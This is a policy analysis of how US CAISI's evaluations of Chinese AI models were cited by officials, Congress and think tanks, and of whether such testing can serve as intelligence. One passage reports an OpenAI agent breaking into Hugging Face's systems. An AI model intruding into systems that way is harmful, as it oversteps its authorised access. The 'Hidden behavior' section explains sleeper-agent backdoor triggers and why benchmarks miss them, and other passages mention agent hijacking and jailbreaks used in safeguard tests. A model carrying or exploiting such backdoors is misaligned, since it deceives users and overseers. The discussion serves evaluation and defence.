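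An open-weight model also has practical advantages for a company investigating a break-in. Investigators have to give the model malicious code and records of the attack, and a closed model's filters may block this material because it looks like an attack in progress. Investigators may also prefer not to send records containing passwords to an outside company. UK AISI lists private hosting, with no data going back to the model's provider, among the benefits of open weights.

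Refusals that make a model safer in a criminal's hands can also make it less useful to a victim. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That works for a hospital that registered before an attack, but one that applies during an attack may have to wait. Both hospitals and attackers can use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

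According to an article in Lawfare, governments can't win by trying to keep dangerous models from criminals, and should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That would mean relying less on safeguards and export bans and doing more to secure government and company systems. Better security helps no matter which country's model an attacker uses. But restrictions can still delay criminals' access to such models, and the lags in the table suggest that a delay of a few months is realistic. The value of that delay depends on how many organizations use it to repair their systems.

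## How officials, Congress and industry used the findings

CAISI can't ban or restrict a model, so its findings matter only if other people act on them. People can use a finding to help make a decision, to justify one they have already made, or to persuade the public. For example, city staff choosing a model to sort residents' email might pick another model after reading about DeepSeek's hijacking rate. A mayor who had already banned Chinese software might quote the rate to defend the ban, while a mayor with no decision to make might quote it in a speech about American technology.

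Dates often show whether a decision came before a finding. It is harder to tell whether a different finding would have changed the decision, because officials rarely say what would have changed their minds.

### Lutnick on DeepSeek

NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

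"Trailing far behind" is a fair description of the hacking results but not of the science and mathematics results, where DeepSeek V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three tests.

All the foreign models in CAISI's evaluation came from DeepSeek, so the results can't show that "foreign AI" in general, including French or Canadian models, is dangerous. The hijacking results do support a narrower warning against giving a DeepSeek agent access to email or passwords without further protection.

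Lutnick also left out the nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek models, which NIST lists among its key findings. Mentioning it would have strengthened his warning about reliance on foreign AI, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that American AI dominates.

He credited the evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan and announced no decision with it, so his statement was mainly persuasion. The administration had told CAISI in the Plan to look for risks in "adversary" systems, so it saw Chinese AI as a threat before it had these results.

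In Congress, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios. LaHood already favored the bill, so he used the findings to justify his position, though they may have informed undecided colleagues. The findings weren't especially relevant to the bill, because a ban on government devices mainly keeps employees' text from reaching DeepSeek's servers in China, and CAISI didn't test how DeepSeek handles data.

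### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the model showed "how you lose the AI race". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that Sacks also warned about American regulation.

Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published their cyber assessment of the model. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the assessment and that Sacks backed him. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi must stop because American frontier models were still ahead. He added that Trump's light approach to regulation was working and that unnecessary rules would be self-sabotage.

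Sacks used both Kimi's success and its shortcomings to argue against regulation. The assessment probably did not shape his view, since he held it before the assessment came out.

The assessment supports part of what Sacks wrote, because the leading American models did far better than Kimi at writing exploits and attacking a simulated network. But the two institutes tested only cyber skills, so their results can't show that American models were ahead in programming, where Kimi had topped leaderboards within a day. Sacks also cited unreleased models in American laboratories, the number of tokens Kimi uses, and the growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which came from the assessment.

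In the passages InternetUA quotes, Sacks didn't mention the assessment's most worrying result, that Kimi had once completed the simulated break-in. An official trying to alarm the public could have quoted it.

Others also used the results to calm fears of Chinese AI. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Shen (2026) wrote that the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's claim that Kimi performed about as well as the best American models.

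CAISI's assessment may also have influenced whether the administration banned advanced Chinese models. On July 20, Axios reported signs that it might ban them, according to Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), but American companies were still using them in November. The assessment could have weakened the case for a ban by making Kimi seem less threatening. But CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) notes that many companies preferred Chinese models because they were cheaper. The administration also had talks with Beijing to protect, so the timing doesn't show that the assessment prevented a ban.

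### A plainer tone at NIST

NIST's writing became plainer after the first report. The title of its DeepSeek announcement included "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", while the next announcement was called "CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking". In it, NIST described Kimi as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, said it still lagged behind leading American models, and saw growing depth in China's AI sector.

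The GLM-5.2 assessment is even more technical. NIST presented the developer's results alongside CAISI's, noted where the developer had not published any, and called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

Officials' statements changed less. In July 2026, Sacks still used a limited test to declare a general American lead, much as Lutnick had done ten months earlier. The main change was in emphasis, as Lutnick had asserted American dominance while warning about foreign AI, whereas Sacks wanted people to stop worrying.

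### The 12-times figure in *Red Lines*

Think tanks also repeated CAISI's findings, sometimes without the original qualifications. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) used the hijacking ratio in *Red Lines*, its June 2026 report on the national-security risks of Chinese AI.

| Source | Models described as vulnerable | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models | The US frontier models that CAISI evaluated |
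| Axios, 2025 | DeepSeek's most secure model | US frontier models |
| *Red Lines*, June 2026 | "DeepSeek-based agents" | "their U.S. counterparts" |

CNAS cites CAISI's report correctly in a footnote, but its sentence presents a result for one model from May 2025 as a current fact about DeepSeek in general. By the time CNAS wrote this, DeepSeek had released V4, which CAISI hadn't tested for hijacking. CNAS also leaves out that the result was for DeepSeek's "most secure" model, which understates the problem, since the other two DeepSeek models presumably did worse.

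The ratio also fits poorly with CNAS's main argument. CNAS wants policymakers to judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how they compare with American ones, but the 12-times figure it cites in support is itself a comparison with American models. DeepSeek's actual hijacking rate would have supported the argument better.

CNAS's best-known recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. CNAS also recommends that Commerce report on China's AI industry twice a year and set security testing practices for cloud companies that host untrusted models. Its other recommendations are cybersecurity alerts, a classified testing program at the Energy Department, and monthly meetings with allies.

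CNAS complained that Commerce had published only three assessments, all weeks or months after the models came out, and had delayed them even after finishing the analysis. CAISI was far from the 72-hour target both before and after *Red Lines* was published.

| Model | Release or announcement | CAISI's results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
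| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |

CAISI was quickest with Kimi K3, but it published only preliminary results on one subject. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, nine days before its publication. Commerce could shorten such a delay without rushing the tests.

CNAS returned to CAISI's findings in August, when it promoted a Just Security article that rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and argued for building up evidence. In its summary, CNAS (2026) calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. The summary doesn't mention a jailbreak, although the high compliance rates in NIST's 2025 announcement came from a test that used one. The phrase "consistently weak" also doesn't account for CAISI's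 July report, in which GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used jailbreaks.

### The advisory on distillation

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In the warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

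The agencies ask American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and share what they find with one another. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the copied text is less useful for training.

These recommendations don't depend on CAISI's scores, which don't appear in the advisory's executive summary. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies refer readers to related NIST guidance, but that is guidance for defenders, not an evaluation of a Chinese model. CAISI estimates how capable a model is, while the agencies describe how its developer may have achieved that capability.

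In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out, so it can't have contributed to the original R1. The dates don't fit as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### The House report of November 2026

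On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

In 2025, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Moolenaar and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked it to test advanced Chinese models against American ones, according to LatestLY. Before CAISI published its censorship results, Moolenaar's committee had also accused DeepSeek of manipulating its answers.

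When the chairmen opened their inquiry in April 2026, they instead cited growing concern about distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). A week earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He warned that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

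The inquiry ended with 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies' systems and their contractors' government work, with few waivers, and out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight program, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product.

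In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee cites one CAISI finding, that the newest model from Z.ai (which the committee calls by its other name, Zhipu) was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The committee also cites an American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That matches the study Anthropic published in September, but the foreword doesn't name Anthropic, so readers can't tell that the finding came from a competitor of Z.ai.

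The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's ranking can't establish this because it compares open-weight models with one another. The comparison with Mythos Preview implies a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six, and Epoch AI's estimate for the same model is six to seven months. CAISI's July estimate that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity would have been better evidence for their claim.

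CAISI's ranking also does little to support a ban on federal use. The ranking measures what an attacker can do with the model, and attackers can download the model whether or not the Agriculture Department uses it. Hijacking rates would be more relevant, because they measure the danger to the agency that runs the model. GLM-5.2 did fairly well on CAISI's hijacking tests.

In their fifth finding, the chairmen warn that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". One of their examples is research, like CrowdStrike's, in which politically sensitive prompts led some Chinese models to write less secure code. CAISI's coding scores wouldn't reveal this, so the chairmen have a good reason to want new kinds of tests.

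The inquiry began five months before CAISI's finding, so the finding can't have prompted it. The finding may have informed the recommendations on critical infrastructure, or the chairmen may have added it to a case they had already decided to make. The chairmen also received classified briefings, so the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### Bans, bills and export controls

The clearest uses of CAISI's findings are in speeches and reports. It is harder to connect them to laws or regulations.

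Several bills would require the government to produce more assessments of Chinese AI. *H.R. 6275* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require the Commerce Secretary to report every year on China's advanced AI capabilities. It was introduced on November 21, 2025, about seven weeks after the DeepSeek evaluation. FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group, supported an annual report, arguing that Congress and the executive branch need shared, authoritative assessments to design export controls.

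The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would also require a report on China's AI power. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* describes a draft bill that would have the State Department compare Chinese and American systems. CAISI may have inspired these proposals by showing that such comparisons were possible. The sponsors may also have thought its reports too few or too narrow, and the timing fits either explanation.

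The House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the office harder for a future administration to close, but the bill isn't a response to any particular finding. Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It is more closely connected to CAISI's work, since CAISI's reports could supply some of the material for that publicity.

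In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, an export control that restricts what American companies may sell to the organizations on it. CAISI published its first evaluation of a Zhipu model 18 months later, so the evaluation can't have led to the listing. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models.

In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of violating export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). CAISI's assessment of Kimi doesn't settle whether this is true, because a hacking score doesn't show which chips a developer used.

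In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the administration's voluntary review of AI risks apparently excludes open-weight models, including those CAISI tested. If so, the findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had not led officials to include such models by mid-August.

### Responses from China and from American companies

Chinese reactions in the press were mostly about threatened restrictions and seldom addressed CAISI's methods or scores. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted experts who attributed the reported push for a ban to American anxiety about losing technological supremacy. It labeled the article with the name of Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. By late July, neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly answered Kratsios's allegation about chips, according to ChinaTechNews.

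The commentary in ChinaTechNews argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without reducing the hacking risk, because everyone else could still download the models. It adds that the models are useful to defenders, citing Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to respond after an OpenAI agent broke into the company's systems.

The companies in the House report told investigators how they use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accepted that hosting models in the United States makes it much less likely that customers' data goes directly to China.

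DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told investigators that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's account suggests that most of its Chinese models would be much easier to replace than that equipment, though other companies may depend on theirs more heavily.

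According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment on the report. The House committees found that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and performance. CAISI's reports could inform that choice, since they cover cost and performance as well as security, but only if the buyer knows which model a product contains. Customers of Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, had no reason to look up CAISI's findings on Kimi until an independent developer identified a Moonshot model as the base of Composer 2.

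## Evaluations as intelligence on foreign AI

US officials had no test results of their own when DeepSeek released V3 and R1 around the turn of 2025. Fist (2025), who testified to the House Science Committee that April for the research organization Institute for Progress, said the government's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's account of its own models. DeepSeek surprised many national security officials, according to The Washington Times (2025), although it had published its research and, as Fist points out, everyone knew that it used American chips. The government had this information but too few people who could quickly interpret it.

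CAISI's evaluations might serve as intelligence, meaning timely, reliable knowledge of a rival's abilities that a decision-maker lacks. Intelligence differs from product testing, which helps a buyer decide whether to use something, and from advocacy, which means finding support for a conclusion already reached.

A single CAISI report can serve as product information, intelligence and advocacy. The rate at which attackers hijack a DeepSeek agent is mostly product information, because the danger falls on whoever installs the agent. Kimi K3's success in a simulated break-in is closer to intelligence, because it concerns what an attacker could do to Americans who have never used the model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement about DeepSeek was advocacy. One test for advocacy is whether the same people would have publicized the opposite result.

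### The argument

The case for treating CAISI as a source of intelligence needs four premises:

1. CAISI can examine the Chinese models that matter.
2. It reports soon enough to affect decisions.
3. It tells officials something they couldn't easily have learned elsewhere.
4. Its results don't depend on what its superiors want to hear.

The premises can hold for some questions but not others. CAISI might assess a model's hacking skill quickly and accurately but provide no information about whether the developer planted a backdoor.

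### Models that CAISI can't download

CAISI can run an open-weight model as often as it likes without the developer knowing. If a Chinese company sold a model only as a service, CAISI would have to send its questions to that company or another host. The developer could close CAISI's account or serve it a better-behaved version of the model. CAISI would also expose its private tests, because the company running the model could copy every PortBench task after one run.

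Before Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and UK AISI ran only a few tests, for hosting reasons that NIST doesn't explain. They published results from one benchmark and one simulated network. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2, and published results for it from nine capability benchmarks as well as tests of hijacking and safeguards.

China could make such downloads rarer. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. CAISI hasn't covered all the models it could download, either. *Red Lines*, the CNAS report, names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). CAISI has published evaluations devoted to models from only three of them, not including Alibaba.

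CAISI can't test models that a company keeps internal, and an American example suggests how much it could miss. Anthropic's staff reportedly used a version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company gave it to selected outsiders in April 2026. A Chinese institute that tested every publicly available American model that March would have missed the one that would soon transform expectations about AI hacking.

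Fist wanted a government team that could predict the abilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and other indirect evidence. CAISI's trend lines could support a rough forecast, but they include only models that Chinese companies chose to release.

Even for a downloaded model, CAISI's scores may understate what a determined group could do. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. The House committee says that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A military unit could then train the model further on its own hacking methods, and CAISI has published no estimate of how much that would help.

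### Hidden behavior

Fist told Congress that developers can build in backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". He cited research in which Anthropic trained models to act as "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a particular condition is met. The condition might be a date, or a sign that the model is running inside an American organization.

An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. If a developer chooses a secret three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible phrases. A million prompts, each containing 1,000 random three-word sequences, would cover at most a billion of them, so the chance of including the secret phrase would be about one in 125,000. Real prompts repeat common phrases, so they would be even less likely to include an unusual one.

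Other triggers are easier to look for. With the weights, CAISI can tell a model that the year is 2030, or that it is working for a Navy contractor, and check whether its code gets worse. But testers can find only the triggers they think to test. CrowdStrike found the flaws in DeepSeek's generated code only because its testers thought to try politically sensitive subjects.

As a longer-term solution, Fist proposed an interpretability research effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, partly to detect hidden backdoors. Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. It requires access to the model's weights, so researchers could use it on Chinese open-weight models if the science were ready.

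NIST lists backdoors among the subjects that CAISI must assess. Finding one would give officials valuable intelligence, but if CAISI searched and found nothing, they would learn only that the triggers it tried hadn't worked.

### From release to report

The table gives the time between each model's release and CAISI's published results. The first evaluation covered three DeepSeek models of very different ages.

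| Model | Released or announced | Results published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 30 to 60 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 (22 to completion) |
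| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 (about 20 from release of weights) |

The 253 days between R1's release and CAISI's evaluation make CAISI look slower than it was, because the administration ordered the evaluations only in July 2025, in the AI Action Plan. CAISI published 69 days later. But by then a House subcommittee had held a hearing on DeepSeek and the Select Committee on the CCP had published a report, without any public government test to rely on.

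CAISI has since taken about a month for most of its reports. The GLM-5.2 report lists July 8 as its completion date but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day it came out, so someone was still updating it that day.

A month's wait for an evaluation is short enough for a purchasing rule that will last for years, but too long for keeping track of which Chinese model is best. Forty-six days after CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, Z.ai surpassed it with the release of GLM-5.2. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 the day before CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2.

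For network defenders, the important date is when attackers can download a model's weights. CAISI and UK AISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 came about 20 days after the weights were released, so attackers had access to the model before defenders could read the assessment.

Defenders can get a much earlier warning from tests of American models. Fasano and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the rapid progress of AI already suggested that other models would also become able to build complete exploits. That forecast was possible without access to a Chinese model, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

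Fist proposed acting on such forecasts through "pre-deployment hardening". American companies would tell the government about new hacking abilities in their own models, then use those models to repair important software before rivals caught up. CAISI's lag estimates could show how long defenders have. For that purpose, a four-month error in the estimated lag would matter more than publishing a report a few weeks late.

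Someone also has to act on a timely warning. The House committee recalls that in 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The House committee says the response to this early warning came far too late.

### Earlier estimates of the American lead

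Officials had several estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI before CAISI published one in months.

| Source | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fist's testimony | April 8, 2025 | About 8 months |
| Unnamed US AI executive, quoted by the House Select Committee | April 16, 2025 | Closer to 3 months than 18 |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Probably 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
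| Epoch AI | January 2, 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | May 1, 2026 | About 8 months |

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) opened its summary with the executive's remark but did not name the speaker or give evidence for the figure. An AI company may benefit if Congress thinks the US lead is small, since a close race strengthens the case for subsidies or lighter regulation. Fox Business's *China closes gap in AI model development* quotes Sacks's estimate, which sounds like a personal judgment.

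Fist estimated a lag of eight months by matching DeepSeek's V3 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using scores from a public leaderboard, and counting from when Anthropic reportedly finished training Sonnet. CAISI counts from a model's release, which would give a lag of about six months because Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024. Fist's estimate therefore agrees with CAISI's later estimate for V4 Pro partly by coincidence.

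Congress had also already heard Epoch AI's figure when CAISI published its estimate. Mahmood (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, had cited the figure 15 days earlier, in testimony to the House Select Committee on April 16, 2026, so lawmakers learned little new from CAISI's number itself.

CAISI's estimate was more useful as a check on DeepSeek's own results, which implied a lag of only two months. Suppose American models have just learned to carry out a new kind of attack, and an electricity company needs six months to repair its systems against it. The company has time if Chinese open-weight models will learn the attack in eight months, but needs emergency measures if they will learn it in two. Epoch AI's average had already suggested the longer lag. CAISI's tests confirmed it for the newest model and identified the weaknesses that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks had hidden.

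### What CAISI adds to private testing

Private companies can evaluate foreign models faster than CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep had evaluated GLM-5.2's security skills by June 25, 2026, nine days after its release. They found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI reported 22 days later that GLM-5.2 was "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

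These results can all be right because the tests measured different skills. CAISI's benchmarks required models to exploit flaws or solve hacking challenges. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 later showed a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. An official might have needed CAISI's report to see that the American lead in hacking remained, and the companies' results to see how close GLM-5.2 was in work that both attackers and defenders do.

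CAISI's private tests helped it challenge the developers' claims, but other testers, including the security company Irregular, also have private tests. Fewer testers can run American models with the outer safeguards switched off. CAISI could also include Mythos Preview in its comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 19 points and Mythos Preview by 36, so a tester without access to Mythos Preview would have measured a gap only about half as large.

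CAISI also published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 before several other evaluators. Anthropic published its analysis 12 days after CAISI's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covered Irregular's results on October 29, six weeks after CAISI's report. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its evaluation on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞.

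CAISI's coverage has gaps, however. UK AISI has published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, a study of a newer Moonshot model, but NIST's list of CAISI news includes no evaluation of that model. If the title is a fair summary, this omission is more serious than any of the delays in the table.

Fist's testimony offers another way to judge CAISI's contribution, because he described the work he wanted a government team to do:

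| Task in Fist's proposal | CAISI's published work on Chinese AI |
|---|---|
| Predict the abilities of unreleased models | Past trends, but no forecast for a particular unreleased model |
| Interpret foreign chip designs and manufacturing claims | None in the model evaluations |
| Combine information from intelligence agencies and US developers | Access to US models is visible in the reports, but any use of secret intelligence is not |
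| Forecast national-security effects, especially in cyber and biology | Tests of current hacking skill and of answers to sensitive biology questions |
| Advise on technical limits for export controls | None in the model evaluations |

CAISI's public record covers only part of this proposal. It measures models well once they exist, while Fist also wanted warnings before they appeared.

Evaluators can't learn some facts about a rival by testing its models. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the cyberspace force of China's military, and another on state support for AI developers. It also cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026, using a Chinese AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CAISI can estimate whether a model could help with such an attack, but investigators have to find out who used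 it.

### The charge of bias

Hartford's charge of protectionism is worth testing because CAISI has duties to American industry. Invented scores are the least likely form of bias, since outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks. CAISI could more easily favor American companies through its choice of tests and reference models, the wording of its summaries, or the timing of publication.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not choose tests based on their results. NIST also published enough detail for critics to find other weaknesses, except in the private tests.

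CAISI has also published results that an advocate for American companies would probably have left out, such as V4 Pro's cost advantage. In the GLM-5.2 report, the Chinese model scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics benchmarks and higher than Mythos Preview on one of those two, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Such findings are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because the administration has argued both that American AI is ahead and that Chinese AI is dangerous. Officials could use a low score for a Chinese model to support the first claim and a high score to support the second. A result that supports neither claim is better evidence of independence. For example, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking makes a Chinese model look safer without making American models look better than they are.

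UK AISI's work provides a stronger check on CAISI's findings. On short hacking tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had matched it to using different tests. Pressure from the US Commerce Department can't easily explain that agreement. But Britain is an American ally, and UK AISI needs American companies' cooperation to test their models without safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of a Chinese model covered only hacking, so it doesn't support CAISI's findings on cost or censorship.

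Bias in what CAISI publishes and when is the hardest kind for outsiders to check. CNAS complained that Commerce had held back finished assessments. CAISI's fastest report was on Kimi K3, and officials used it to calm fears about Chinese AI, though the report's narrow scope could easily explain its speed. CAISI could reduce suspicion by announcing in advance which models and subjects it will test and when it will publish the results.

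### Ties to the security agencies

CAISI's mandate tells it to conduct evaluations together with the security and intelligence agencies, as well as develop test methods with them.

CAISI also oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group of staff from several agencies. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, leading American companies agreed to submit models to the group before release, and the administration didn't disclose the details. These agreements cover American models, so they aren't evidence of a secret program to test Chinese ones. But TRAINS could run many of the same tests on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

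Little is known about CAISI's unpublished work on Chinese AI. CNAS's complaint about delays implies that Commerce had finished analyses it hadn't released. UK AISI measured the lag of open-weight models through most of 2025 but published its analysis only in July 2026, so a government institute can know much more than it has published. The House committees attached a classified annex to their report, but the opening of the public report doesn't name CAISI as a source for the annex.

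CAISI may have searched Chinese models for backdoors and kept the results secret, or never searched. Secret work could make CAISI much more valuable to officials than its public reports alone would, but it can't support a public argument for the office because outsiders can't check its quality.

### A standards body or an intelligence agency

Fist considered NIST a "viable institutional home" for a team that analyzes foreign AI, citing its flexible hiring rules, relatively high pay and technical credibility. National security isn't NIST's core mission, so he thought the Commerce Secretary or the National Security Council would have to assign it the work. He also wanted the government to recruit people who had worked on the largest models. He said these people are often in their 20s, while the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45.

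CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department conduct rapid public assessments and the Energy Department conduct classified adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave.

Some in Congress want CAISI to keep handling both evaluation and standards. At a hearing with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, one lawmaker described a planned Great American AI Act that would formalize both roles, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

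A standards body has a stronger claim than an intelligence agency to test models that anyone can download. Keeping the results secret gains little when the developer can run the same public tests. Publishing the results lets hospitals, electricity companies and allied governments use them, and lets critics find mistakes. American companies may also be more willing to lend an unfiltered model to a voluntary testing office than to an intelligence agency, especially if they have many foreign customers.

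An intelligence agency is better placed than CAISI to learn about a model inside a Chinese laboratory or the chips used to train it. That work may require intercepting messages or using human sources, and CAISI's mandate gives it no power to do either.

Searching for backdoors calls for CAISI's skill at running models and for some secrecy, because if CAISI published the triggers it had tried, a developer would know to avoid them. CNAS's proposal for classified testing makes the most sense for this search, provided that the testers can warn the public when they find a backdoor.
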